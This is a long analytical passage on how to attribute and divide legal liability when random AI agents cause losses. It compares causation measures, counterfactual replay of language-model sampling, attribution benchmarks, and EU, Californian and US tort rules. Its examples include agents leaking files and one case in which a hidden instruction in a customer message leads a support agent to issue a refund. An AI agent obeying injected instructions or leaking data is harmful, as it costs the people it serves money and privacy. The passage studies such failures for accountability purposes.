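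AI agents make the problem worse because one vendor may cause the same kind of loss many times. Suppose a careless vendor's agent leaks files in 4% of jobs, and a careful vendor's agent would have leaked them in 3%. If every leak by the careful vendor's agent would also have happened with the careless vendor's agent, carelessness accounts for a quarter of the leaks. When statistics are the only evidence, no customer can show that carelessness probably caused their loss, and the vendor never pays. If a careful vendor's agent would instead have leaked files in 1% of jobs, carelessness accounts for three quarters of the leaks, and the vendor pays for all of them.

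*Sindell* and *Barker* come closest to the third view, which divides liability according to the risk that each agent created. But the courts in both cases used risk as a substitute for evidence that nobody could obtain. In run 2 the logs show that only agent B sent the file, so neither case would support charging agent A's vendor 86% of the loss.

### Bringing formal causation into law

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to make formal definitions useful to lawyers. In *Causal analysis for attributing responsibility in legal cases*, Chockler, Fenton and colleagues (2015) applied the degrees of responsibility and blame to the Baby P case, in which a British child died of abuse after several public services had missed chances to protect him. Lagnado and Gerstenberg argue in *Causation in legal and moral reasoning* that causal models can solve many of the problems of the but-for test,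 and that legal ideas of causation are closely related to everyday ones.

Andreas, Armgardt and Gunther (2022), in *Counterfactuals for causal responsibility in legal contexts*, found the Halpern-Pearl definitions too complicated for most lawyers and started from legal duties instead. Under their definition, a person is causally responsible for a harm if they belong to a group that meets two conditions: the harm would not have happened if everyone in the group had done their duty, and it would still have happened if only some of them had.

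Two arsonists who each set a fire large enough to destroy a house form such a group. A group that also includes the homeowner, who was sitting in the backyard, fails the second condition, because the house would have survived if the two arsonists alone had obeyed the law. The reference to duties also limits responsibility for omissions. If Bob promises to water Ann's plant and lets it die, he is responsible for its death, but Queen Elizabeth II is not, although she could have watered it too.

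In another example, a company's board votes 9–2 to keep selling a product despite reports that it is toxic. Any four of the nine, but no fewer, could have reversed the decision by doing their duty, so each of the nine is causally responsible. Chockler and Halpern's score would be 1/4 for each. Andreas and colleagues don't need this score, because they aim to stop every director from pleading that one vote made no difference.

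An AI agent has no legal duties, so the relevant duties would be its vendor's or deployer's. Under the definition, the test would then be whether the file would have stayed private if the vendors had tested their agents properly. This may have no clear answer for an agent that acts at random, since better testing might only have made the leak less likely.

Liepiņa and colleagues wrote a program that checks six formal notions of cause against six legal scenarios. None gave the intuitively right answer in all six. Halpern's 2015 definition failed only in an asbestos case with three employers, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. It counted each pair of exposures as a cause but no single exposure. A version of NESS that follows the causal path one step at a time got that case right but failed in another, where a sergeant tells a soldier to shoot a prisoner and threatens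 to do it himself if the soldier refuses. Since the prisoner dies either way, this version did not count the soldier's shot as a cause.

They recommend choosing whichever definition suits the case. But someone must already have a view about who caused the harm to know which definition suits it. Their asbestos example also simplifies *Fairchild*, the case it comes from. They present it as a case with more causes than necessary, whereas the House of Lords had to deal with uncertainty about which exposure had caused the disease. A deterministic model in which everyone knows how much asbestos was enough leaves out this uncertainty, which made *Fairchild* important.

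Another line of work treats legal reasoning as argument and counterargument. *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to factual causes, and the 2026 paper adds Wright's defences. Its program first finds the causes with a form of the NESS test, then presumes that each cause is legally relevant unless a defence applies. Given the facts of *Kingston* and the assumption that the second fire was natural, the program identifies both fires as causes but classifies the railway's fire as not legally relevant.

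Pisano, Prakken and Sartor suggest that Chockler and Halpern's score could help define degrees of liability, but say this is separate from deciding whether a cause counts in law. They also object that the degree of blame rests on purely subjective probabilities, whereas legal foreseeability concerns what a reasonable person could have foreseen. This objection is overstated, because Chockler and Halpern explicitly allow the formula to use the beliefs someone ought to have had.

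### The law on AI harms in December 2026

Recent legislation on AI also avoids degrees of causation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software such as AI systems, without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

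The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A court must also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link in question is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They change who bears the risk of uncertainty, but the claimant still recovers either in full or not at all, and a one-in-three chance would probably not count as "likely".

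The directive would not help the owner of the leaked file if the owner is a company, because it protects only natural persons. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely economic losses or breaches of privacy, so the owner would have to rely on a contract or on national law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. This would have helped victims of agents that act at random, who may be able to prove carelessness but not that it caused the particular output that harmed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

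California's Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section expressly allows the defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A vendor therefore cannot blame its agent's random choice as if the agent were an independent wrongdoer, but it can still argue that the loss would have happened anyway or that another vendor was more at fault.

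### How a jury divided fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how fault can be divided after a harm involving automation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

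Tesla blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this strategy had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. This time the victims were bystanders, and they said the car should have had three more safeguards: one to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these safeguards and argues that Tesla had no duty to install them.

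In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee, who had already settled. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which totaled about $129 million, was $42.6 million. CBT News reported that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

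The 2004 score could not have produced the jury's division of 67% and 33%. On the victims' account, either McGee's watching the road or a safeguard in the car would have prevented the crash. That makes both failures but-for causes, so each scores 1. The Shapley value would give each a score of 1/2. The jury's percentages reflect a judgment about how badly each party behaved, and the model has no information for calculating that judgment.

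A small change in how jurors divide fault can affect both the compensation and arguments over much larger punitive damages. The Chamber of Commerce objects that the punitive damages against Tesla are almost five times its share of the compensatory damages. They are only about 1.6 times the whole $129 million loss. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

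### Dividing the bill still requires a measure

The lawyers' case is strong on whether a defendant is liable but weaker on how liable defendants should share the cost. Joint and several liability postpones that question until one of them has paid. The EU directive, for example, allows courts to hold each of several companies liable for all of the same damage and leaves their claims against one another to national law.

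National laws generally require the court to consider causation again at that stage. In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires a contribution that is just and equitable given the extent of each person's responsibility for the damage. Judges interpret responsibility to include both blameworthiness and "causative potency". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, lists the strength of the causal connection and the nature of each person's risky conduct as factors. "Causative potency" and "strength of the causal connection" both imply that causation comes in degrees, but neither source gives a method for measuring them.

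A lawyer could answer that judges and juries have managed without a formula, and that a precise number might give false authority to a contestable model. They might also say that companies can divide liability in advance by contract. Vendors and deployers often agree on caps and indemnities, and the EU directive lets a manufacturer waive its claim against a small company that supplied defective software. But a contract binds only its parties. Agents A and B may come from vendors that have never dealt with each other, and the companies or their insurers would then have to negotiate based on what a court would probably decide.

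A formal measure could help with the causal part of that negotiation, though how much depends on the structure of the case. If every party's failure was a but-for cause, as the victims claimed in *Benavides*, the 2004 score is 1 for everyone and only fault can distinguish them. A measure is more useful when the parties' contributions differ. Suppose a leak requires either agent A's message alone or messages from both B and C, and all three send theirs. As with the three guards, each agent scores 1/2 under the original definition, while the Shapley value gives agent A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. On a $100,000 loss, agent A's vendor would pay $33,333 in proportion to the original scores and $66,667 under the Shapley value. Neither the 1978 Act nor the *Restatement* specifies which of these numbers measures causative potency.

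## Can anyone know what a random agent would have done otherwise?

Any test of whether an act made a difference compares what happened with something that did not happen. For the leaked file, this is easy because neither agent reads the other's messages. It is harder when a change alters what a random agent reads, because the agent's probabilities change too. We then have to assume what the agent would have done with the same luck under the new probabilities. This assumption is called a coupling.

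### One leak and three answers

Suppose a company can give its agent a short instruction or a long one. In tests, the agent leaks a file in half of its jobs with either instruction. The company uses the long one, and the agent leaks a file. Would the short one have prevented the leak?

A structural model gives an answer once it specifies how the random draw u leads to a leak. Three couplings fit the tests equally well:

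- The agent leaks if u is below 0.5, whichever instruction it reads. This leak would have happened anyway, so the choice of instruction has a degree of responsibility of 0.
- With the long instruction the agent leaks if u is below 0.5, and with the short one if u is 0.5 or more. The short instruction would have prevented this leak, so the choice scores 1.
- The agent has a separate draw for each instruction. The short instruction would have prevented the leak in half of the contexts that fit the facts, so the choice scores 1/2 on average.

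Here is how 1,000 jobs would divide under each coupling:

| Coupling | Leaks with either instruction | Leaks only with the long one | Leaks only with the short one | Never leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same draw, same result | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Same draw, opposite result | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Separate draws | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Each row predicts 500 leaks with the long instruction and 500 with the short one. A job runs with only one instruction, and repeating it with the other normally means a new random draw, so further testing cannot show which row is true. Mixing the first two couplings can produce any average score between 0 and 1. Tests do show the net effect, which is zero in every row because the long instruction causes as many leaks as it prevents.

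The 2004 score is undefined here until someone picks a coupling, so the first view depends on that choice, as does a court that applies the but-for test. Beckers's rule gives a variable a fresh draw when its inputs change, which amounts to the third coupling and yields 1/2. Fenton-Glynn's definition and the Shapley shares avoid the choice because they need only the probability of harm after each intervention. The long instruction did not raise that probability, so it is not a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition and its Shapley share is 0. But if the second coupling were true, the long instruction would have caused 500 leaks, and the owners of those files would have a sound complaint that neither measure reflects.

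### What data can establish

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how far data can narrow the answer. Their probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the act, given that both happened. If the risk of harm is p₁ with the act and p₀ without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

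The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people if they had not been exposed. A tester can ensure this by assigning instructions at random. No tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions. For the two instructions, p₁ and p₀ are both 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

In the insecticide case, spraying raises the chance of a cold from 0.2 to 0.3. The lower bound is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, the figure Chockler and Halpern used, and the upper bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1. At the upper bound, 30 of every 100 neighbours catch a cold only if Joe sprays, 20 catch one only if he does not, and 50 never catch one. By spraying, Joe would then have caused all 30 colds and prevented 20 others.

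The probability of necessity rises by 1/30 for each neighbour per hundred whom the spraying protects from a cold, so the figure of 1/3 is exact only if spraying never prevents one. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It is plausible for insecticide, although the smell might keep a few people indoors and away from infection. The net increase is 10 colds per hundred neighbours under any coupling, so Joe always pays for the net harm under proportional liability.

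The bounds also clarify the legal rule about doubled risk. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, the probability of necessity exceeds 1/2, with or without the no-prevention assumption. The reverse does not hold. Joe's spraying multiplies the risk by only 1.5, which does not prove that a neighbour's cold would probably have happened anyway.

The range can be narrow when an act greatly changes the risk. The customer-support agent described earlier denies a request with probability 0.019 at temperature 1 and 0.001 at temperature 0.5. If it denies one at temperature 1, the probability that the lower setting would have prevented the denial is between about 0.95 and 1, so the choice of coupling makes little difference.

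Extra data can sometimes help too. In a hypothetical lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, a man died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it, which by itself gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. Outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who declined it. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Those who declined it account for all 28, so none of its users would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and the probability of necessity is 1.

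This works because the patients' choices were related to their health. A random number inside an agent is unrelated to the company's choice of instruction, so comparing tests with field records would not narrow the range in the same way. Knowing the steps between an act and its outcome may help more. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to tighten the bounds when an investigator knows only part of the causal structure.

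Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, consider a case in which an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast scans, she dies of cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that regular scans would have saved her. They calculate the highest and lowest values this probability can take across all the mechanisms that fit the medical data. Her own history matters, because a patient who died immediately after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who died two years later, and so would have had a smaller chance of surviving with scans.

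Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) note in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that, without further assumptions, the bounds on a single step are often loose or simply 0 and 1, and that they compound along a run. The probabilities are also estimates from limited data. They therefore look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have achieved a better result under every model consistent with the data and their assumptions. Using the size of that set in place of the 2004 count would give a more cautious score, since a change would count only if it worked whatever the chance outcomes had been.

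### The Gumbel-Max assumption

Many researchers assume a particular coupling because they prefer a single answer to a range. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed the most common choice after showing that a simpler coupling gives odd results.

The simpler method gives each outcome its own segment of the interval from 0 to 1, as in the customer-support agent's choice of move. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The second occurs, so the random number u lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A different action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The range from 0.25 to 0.5 would then belong to the third outcome, so the model implies that the third would have occurred, even though the action would have made it less likely and left the second as likely as before.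 If the modeller swaps the segments of the third and fourth outcomes, the answer changes to the fourth. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so nobody can tell from data which order is right.

A Gumbel-Max model gives each outcome its own random number instead. For outcome j, it draws gⱼ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, and picks the outcome with the highest value of

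log pⱼ + gⱼ

Outcomes chosen in this way have exactly the probabilities pⱼ. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we keep every gⱼ and replace each pⱼ with the new probability p′ⱼ.

The main argument for this model is that it satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, outcome j could have replaced it only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

The outcome can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor. In the example, the factor is 1 for the second outcome, 0.83 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth, so the second outcome could have changed to the fourth but not to the third.

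Oberst and Sontag prove that when there are only two possible outcomes, stability implies no prevention. The choice between the two instructions then scores 0, and the spraying has a probability of necessity of exactly 1/3. A Gumbel-Max model therefore gives the lowest value that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow in any case with two possible outcomes. This favours defendants, so a claimant could fairly ask why a court should adopt it.

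Oberst and Sontag say that their mechanism is "indistinguishable from any other causal mechanism based on data alone", so the case for it rests on intuition about stability. Haugh and Singal argue that this intuition needs support from knowledge of the field in question. In their example, a patient's outcome is "bad", "better" or "best" with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If an untreated patient has the "better" outcome, stability allows that the same patient would have had a "bad" outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. Stability allows this even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Haugh and Singal also show that other mechanisms satisfy stability, so accepting the condition does not by itself justify choosing Gumbel noise.

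*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also objects that a Gumbel-Max model can make one of two other outcomes more likely and the other less, even when the observation carries no information about which was more likely. Their relative chances should stay the same in that case. The objection applies to the scores that Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated for card players using this model. They acknowledge that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

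### Replaying a language model's luck

Engineers can inspect and change the software that produces a language model's random draws, whereas a patient's hidden susceptibility is a matter of speculation. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a Gumbel-Max sampler that saves the state of the random number generator at each token. They can then change a word and regenerate the rest of the text with the original noise. Reusing the same seed is not enough, because restarting generation partway through a text matches the draws with the wrong tokens.

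In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the story with the same sampling noise. It began the same way, but the captain wished for her lost love and he came back. With fresh noise, the text departed from the original after a few tokens. They also changed single tokens in Llama's and Ministral-8B-Instruct's answers to 2,000 questions. At every setting they tried, reusing the noise produced text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

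The captain's name should not have affected the ending. If a detail like that can change how a story ends, it may also change whether an agent sends a file. An investigator who compares two instructions therefore risks measuring the effect of an incidental word.

Without a saved generator state, the investigator has to infer the noise from the text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) randomly draw noise values that would make the model produce the same text. Many noise values fit the same text, so the method yields a range of alternative texts. In one experiment they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. The location changed to Rome in 54.6% of the new versions and stayed Paris in 45.4%, and unrelated parts of the sentences changed as well. Ravfogel and colleagues accept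 that other samplers would give different alternatives, and they defend Gumbel noise mainly on the grounds that it is well established in research on decision-making. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same technique to student writing, where the recovered noise controls how closely a new text resembles the original.

In a sense, the software determines the right coupling, because engineers can inspect the sampler and there is a fact about what it would have produced from the same draws. But that fact can depend on trivial details. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated pairs of token distributions that differed by about 0.18, meaning that 18% of the probability would have to move to turn one into the other. The best possible coupling picks the same token from both 82% of the time. In one test with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, the segment method did so 41%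 of the time. With a more realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its agreement fell as low as 0.4%. A small change early in the list of tokens moves the boundary of every later segment, so the same u lands on a different token.

Mahale used artificial distributions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models, but the problem would remain. Two vendors could sell agents with identical probabilities but different samplers. The same instruction could then be a cause of one vendor's leak and not the other's because engineers had numbered the tokens differently. That seems a poor basis for liability. The sampler also cannot show how a customer would have replied to a different message.

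### Rerunning an agent from one step

Shah avoids choosing a coupling by rerunning the agent with new random draws. To test step k of a failed run, Shah's program restores everything to how it was before that step, draws a new action from the same policy and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and measures how far the failure rate falls. This is in effect the third coupling, in which the draws are separate.

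In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The mistake is in the agent's decision, one step before the refund call that moves the money.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, including the step that mattered, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have a large effect. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a redraw still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed to the failure. For failures that need two mistakes, the program also calculates Shapley values. In a simulated run with two necessary mistakes and one harmless step, the mistakes received 0.44 and 0.45, and the harmless step received about 0. Shah regards it as double counting to hold each mistake fully responsible, as the 2004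 score would by giving each a 1.

Mahale shows how serious the problem with fresh draws can be, using a chain of four steps numbered 0 to 3. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that matters. Step 3 carries out the decision by copying step 1 with probability 0.9 and doing the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the run under study, steps 1 and 3 both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome from redrawing each step:

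| Step | Role | Later steps get fresh draws | Later steps reuse their draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Carries out the decision | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If later steps get fresh draws, redrawing the useless step 0 has the same effect as redrawing the decisive step 1, because either way step 1 becomes a new coin flip and the average outcome is 0.5. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so more samples would not distinguish the two steps. Reusing the original draws distinguishes them here, because redrawing step 0 then leaves steps 1 and 3 unchanged.

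But reusing draws can hide a real cause. In about one run in ten, the draw at step 3 makes that step do the opposite of step 1. One of the two is then 1 and the other 0, whatever the retrieval returns, so the outcome is always 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval then has no effect on the outcome, even though the retrieval contributes to it directly, because its direct and indirect effects cancel.

Halpern and Pearl's contingencies solve this kind of problem. If we hold step 3 at its actual value, changing the retrieval changes the outcome, so the retrieval is a cause. It scores 1 under the 2004 rule and 1/2 under the adapted rule that counts facts held fixed. Mahale also holds step 3 fixed to calculate what statisticians call a direct effect, whose average size in these runs is 0.25. But the combination of a changed retrieval and the actual step 3 may be one the agent would rarely have produced.

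The choice of method can also determine which component an investigator names. Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain and got step 3 every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect, estimated with reused draws, gave step 1 in 52 of those runs. Mahale does not call either answer wrong, because the first identifies where the outcome was settled and the second identifies the step whose action made the most difference. The distinction could decide which vendor is liable if one supplied the retrieval tool and another supplied the agent that acted on what it retrieved.

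Another weakness of redrawing is that it measures zero effect when an agent would take the same action on every draw. An agent that always leaks the file would therefore seem to have no influence on the leak, and a vendor could exploit this. An investigator has to force a different action in such cases, which raises the question of what the agent should have done instead.

### Separating the agent from its surroundings

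How many causes a replay can find depends on which variables the investigator can change. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied simulated agents that handle payment problems while the messages they rely on arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. The agents follow fixed rules and the faults follow a recorded schedule, so repairing one message and rerunning the episode shows exactly what would have happened without that fault. This requires no coupling, but the results provide little evidence about language models, which Sharma did not test.

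Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes. One fault caused the loss in 169 of them. In 126, two faults caused it together, and repairing either would have prevented it. In 70, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. In the remaining 180, the agent's own policy caused it. Harmless faults served as distractors.

A method that could change only the agents' actions found none of the message faults. It attributed to the agents $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused. Sharma points out that the method could not have found these faults, because its model had no variable for a message. Repairing one message at a time worked for the first two groups of faults but failed in all 70 episodes where either fault alone was enough to cause the loss, for the same reason that the but-for test fails for run 1. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed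 the loss found the planted cause in every episode, as did the Shapley value. The search took an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, while the Shapley method took 280.1.

Sharma cites Chockler and Halpern when discussing cases with two sufficient faults but does not calculate their score, which would follow from the search. A message scores 1 if repairing it alone is enough to prevent the loss, and 1/2 if the smallest repair that includes it has one other member. In one episode, a lost settlement message and a reordered bank message together cost a merchant $28. Repairing either would have prevented the loss, so each would score 1, while the Shapley value assigns $14 to each. The method limited to the agent's actions attributes the whole $28 to a failure to ship the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

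The no-prevention assumption failed for an agent that shipped goods at the first sign of payment. On balance, the agent lost less money with the faults than without them, because the missing message was sometimes the one that would have led it to ship too soon. The faults prevented some losses and caused others. If they had been the act under investigation, a formula based on the no-prevention assumption would have understated how many losses they caused.

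### What failure-attribution benchmarks measure

Other researchers test whether a program can find the decisive mistake by analysing the transcript of a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that mistake as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds this step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it finds the right agent, which is easier and closer to the question of which vendor is involved.

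The best-known benchmark is Who&When. Shah gives the best step accuracy on it as about 14%, but that figure comes from the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, so it doesn't show what methods can do in late 2026. Mahale also notes that it averages four test settings. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a newer method, AgenTracer, which trains a model on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled mistakes. *BLADE* (2026) uses an extended benchmark, Who&When Pro, with three types of multi-agent system, and removes data that would reveal where the testers had inserted errors. Both *BLADE* and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withhold the correct answer to the original task. Someone investigating a leak has an easier starting point, because they already know what went wrong.

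Even perfect accuracy would not show what a random agent would have done otherwise, because whoever labels a step as decisive has already assumed that the run would have succeeded without that error. The labels also name only one step, while a failure can have several causes. If both agents sent the file, the "earliest" decisive error would be the first message, although the 2004 score gives each agent 1/2 in the simple model. Sharma reports that the creators of another benchmark, MP-Bench, similarly object to treating one explanation as uniquely correct.

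### The records an investigator needs

An ordinary log of messages and tool calls is enough to score run 1 and run 2. Replaying an agent under different conditions takes much more. Mahale lists twelve requirements, of which these matter most for replay:

- the order of the steps, with the full input and output of each;
- a key that reproduces the random draw at each step and does not depend on the text the agent was reading;
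- the probabilities from which the model chose each token;
- the versions of the model, software and chips, and whether other customers' traffic could affect the output;
- the outside information that each tool read, and whether rerunning the tool would have real effects, such as sending another email.

Of these records, the token probabilities are the most expensive to store. The random key costs almost nothing if engineers plan for it, but nobody can add it after an incident. Without it, an investigator has to use fresh draws or infer the noise. These records make a replay possible, but they do not justify any particular coupling. No company has yet tried to keep all of them.

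The EU AI Act will require some logging, but much less than this. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mahale reads this as requiring logs good enough to identify risks, monitor the product after its release and let the company using the system monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. A provider of a credit-scoring agent could therefore comply without recording random draws or token probabilities. An agent that only handles a company's files might not count as high-risk.

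The duty to keep logs under Article 12 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Mahale, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. Since August 2026, Article 86 has given people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, and Article 73 has required providers to investigate serious incidents. For about sixteen months, a provider may therefore have to investigate a failure without having had a duty to keep the logs that would explain it.

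A technical standard could eventually require more detail. The European Commission's request for one refers to Article 12 for the content of the logs, and a draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. Once the duty applies, companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation. If agents A and B come from different vendors, each vendor may hold the logs for half of the run, and the first half may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for the second.

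## One loss under every measure, and how people judge such cases

Even with perfect logs, people would still have to decide whether vendors should pay for what their agents did in a particular run or for the risk the agents brought to it. The table applies four rules to the $100,000 leak. Each pair lists Agent A's vendor first, and the last column covers a leak for which neither vendor can produce a log.

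| Rule | Run 1 (both sent) | Run 2 (only B sent) | Leak with no logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 score × loss | $50,000 / $50,000 | $0 / $100,000 | no answer |
| Expected responsibility, given the evidence | $50,000 / $50,000 | $0 / $100,000 | $86,364 / $13,636 |
| Shapley division of the policies' risk | $86,364 / $13,636 | $86,364 / $13,636 | $86,364 / $13,636 |
| Joint and several liability | either can owe $100,000 | $0 / $100,000 | $100,000 / $0 |

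The last row assumes that both vendors were careless and that a court would accept failure rates as proof, which is not certain. Agent A sends the file in 91% of all leaks and agent B in 18%. Without logs, the owner could therefore show that agent A probably contributed but could not show the same for agent B. If neither vendor ever kept logs, agent A's vendor would pay $55,000 per job on average and agent B's vendor would pay nothing.

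### The same average bill

Over many jobs, each vendor pays the same amount whether it pays by the run with the 2004 score or by the risk. Agent A's vendor pays an average of $47,500 per job under both rules. This is 0.45 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $50,000 by the run, and 0.55 × $86,364 by the risk.

Agent B's vendor pays $7,500 per job either way. Over 1,000 jobs, if the vendors pay by risk, agent B's vendor pays about $6.1 million towards leaks that agent A caused alone. Agent A's vendor pays $4.3 million towards leaks that agent B caused alone, and $1.8 million more than half the cost of the joint leaks. Those two amounts also total about $6.1 million, so the vendors' extra payments cancel.

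Vendors therefore benefit equally from safety work under both rules, as long as someone keeps measuring the failure rates. If agent A's vendor cut its leak rate from 0.5 to 0.25, its average bill would fall to $23,750 under either rule. If the court kept using the old 86% share, the average bill would fall only to about $28,100.

The reward is also slightly too large. Agent B's vendor would save $7,500 per job by stopping its agent from ever leaking, but the expected loss would fall by only $5,000, from $55,000 to $50,000. The other $2,500 would shift to agent A's vendor. Agent B's vendor would therefore have reason to spend $7,000 per job on a safeguard worth $5,000.

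The two rules differ in how they treat a single case, how much the bills vary and what evidence they need. In run 2, paying by the risk charges agent A's vendor $86,364 for a leak its agent had no part in. Paying by the run avoids that but makes bills less predictable. Agent B's vendor would pay nothing in 90% of jobs and $50,000 or $100,000 in the rest, with a standard deviation of about $23,800. Under paying by the risk, it would pay $13,636 after every leak, with a standard deviation of about $6,800. A flat charge of $7,500 per job, like an insurance premium, would remove the variation.

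Basing payment on what happened in each run requires logs, and the party that holds them may prefer to lose them. After run 2, agent B's vendor owes $100,000 if the logs survive and $13,636 if they do not. A court could remove this incentive by presuming that an agent whose log is missing sent the file.

Paying by the risk requires failure rates, which are hard to estimate precisely. If agent B leaked the file in 10 of 100 tests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. With agent A's rate fixed at 50%, agent B's vendor would owe between $5,800 and $20,700 after each leak, depending on the rate the court accepted for agent B.

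### When both acts are needed

The two rules no longer give the same result when each message contains half of a password. Under the 2004 score, each vendor would then owe the full $100,000 after a loss. Each would owe an average of $5,000 per job, which is the whole expected loss, compared with $2,500 under the Shapley division.

Charging the loss twice nevertheless gives each vendor the right incentive. If agent A's vendor halved its failure rate, the expected loss would fall by $2,500 per job. The vendor would save the full $2,500 under the 2004 score but only $1,250 under the Shapley division, so it might reject a safeguard worth buying. To keep the incentive without giving the owner a windfall, the second $100,000 would have to go to someone other than the owner, for example as a fine.

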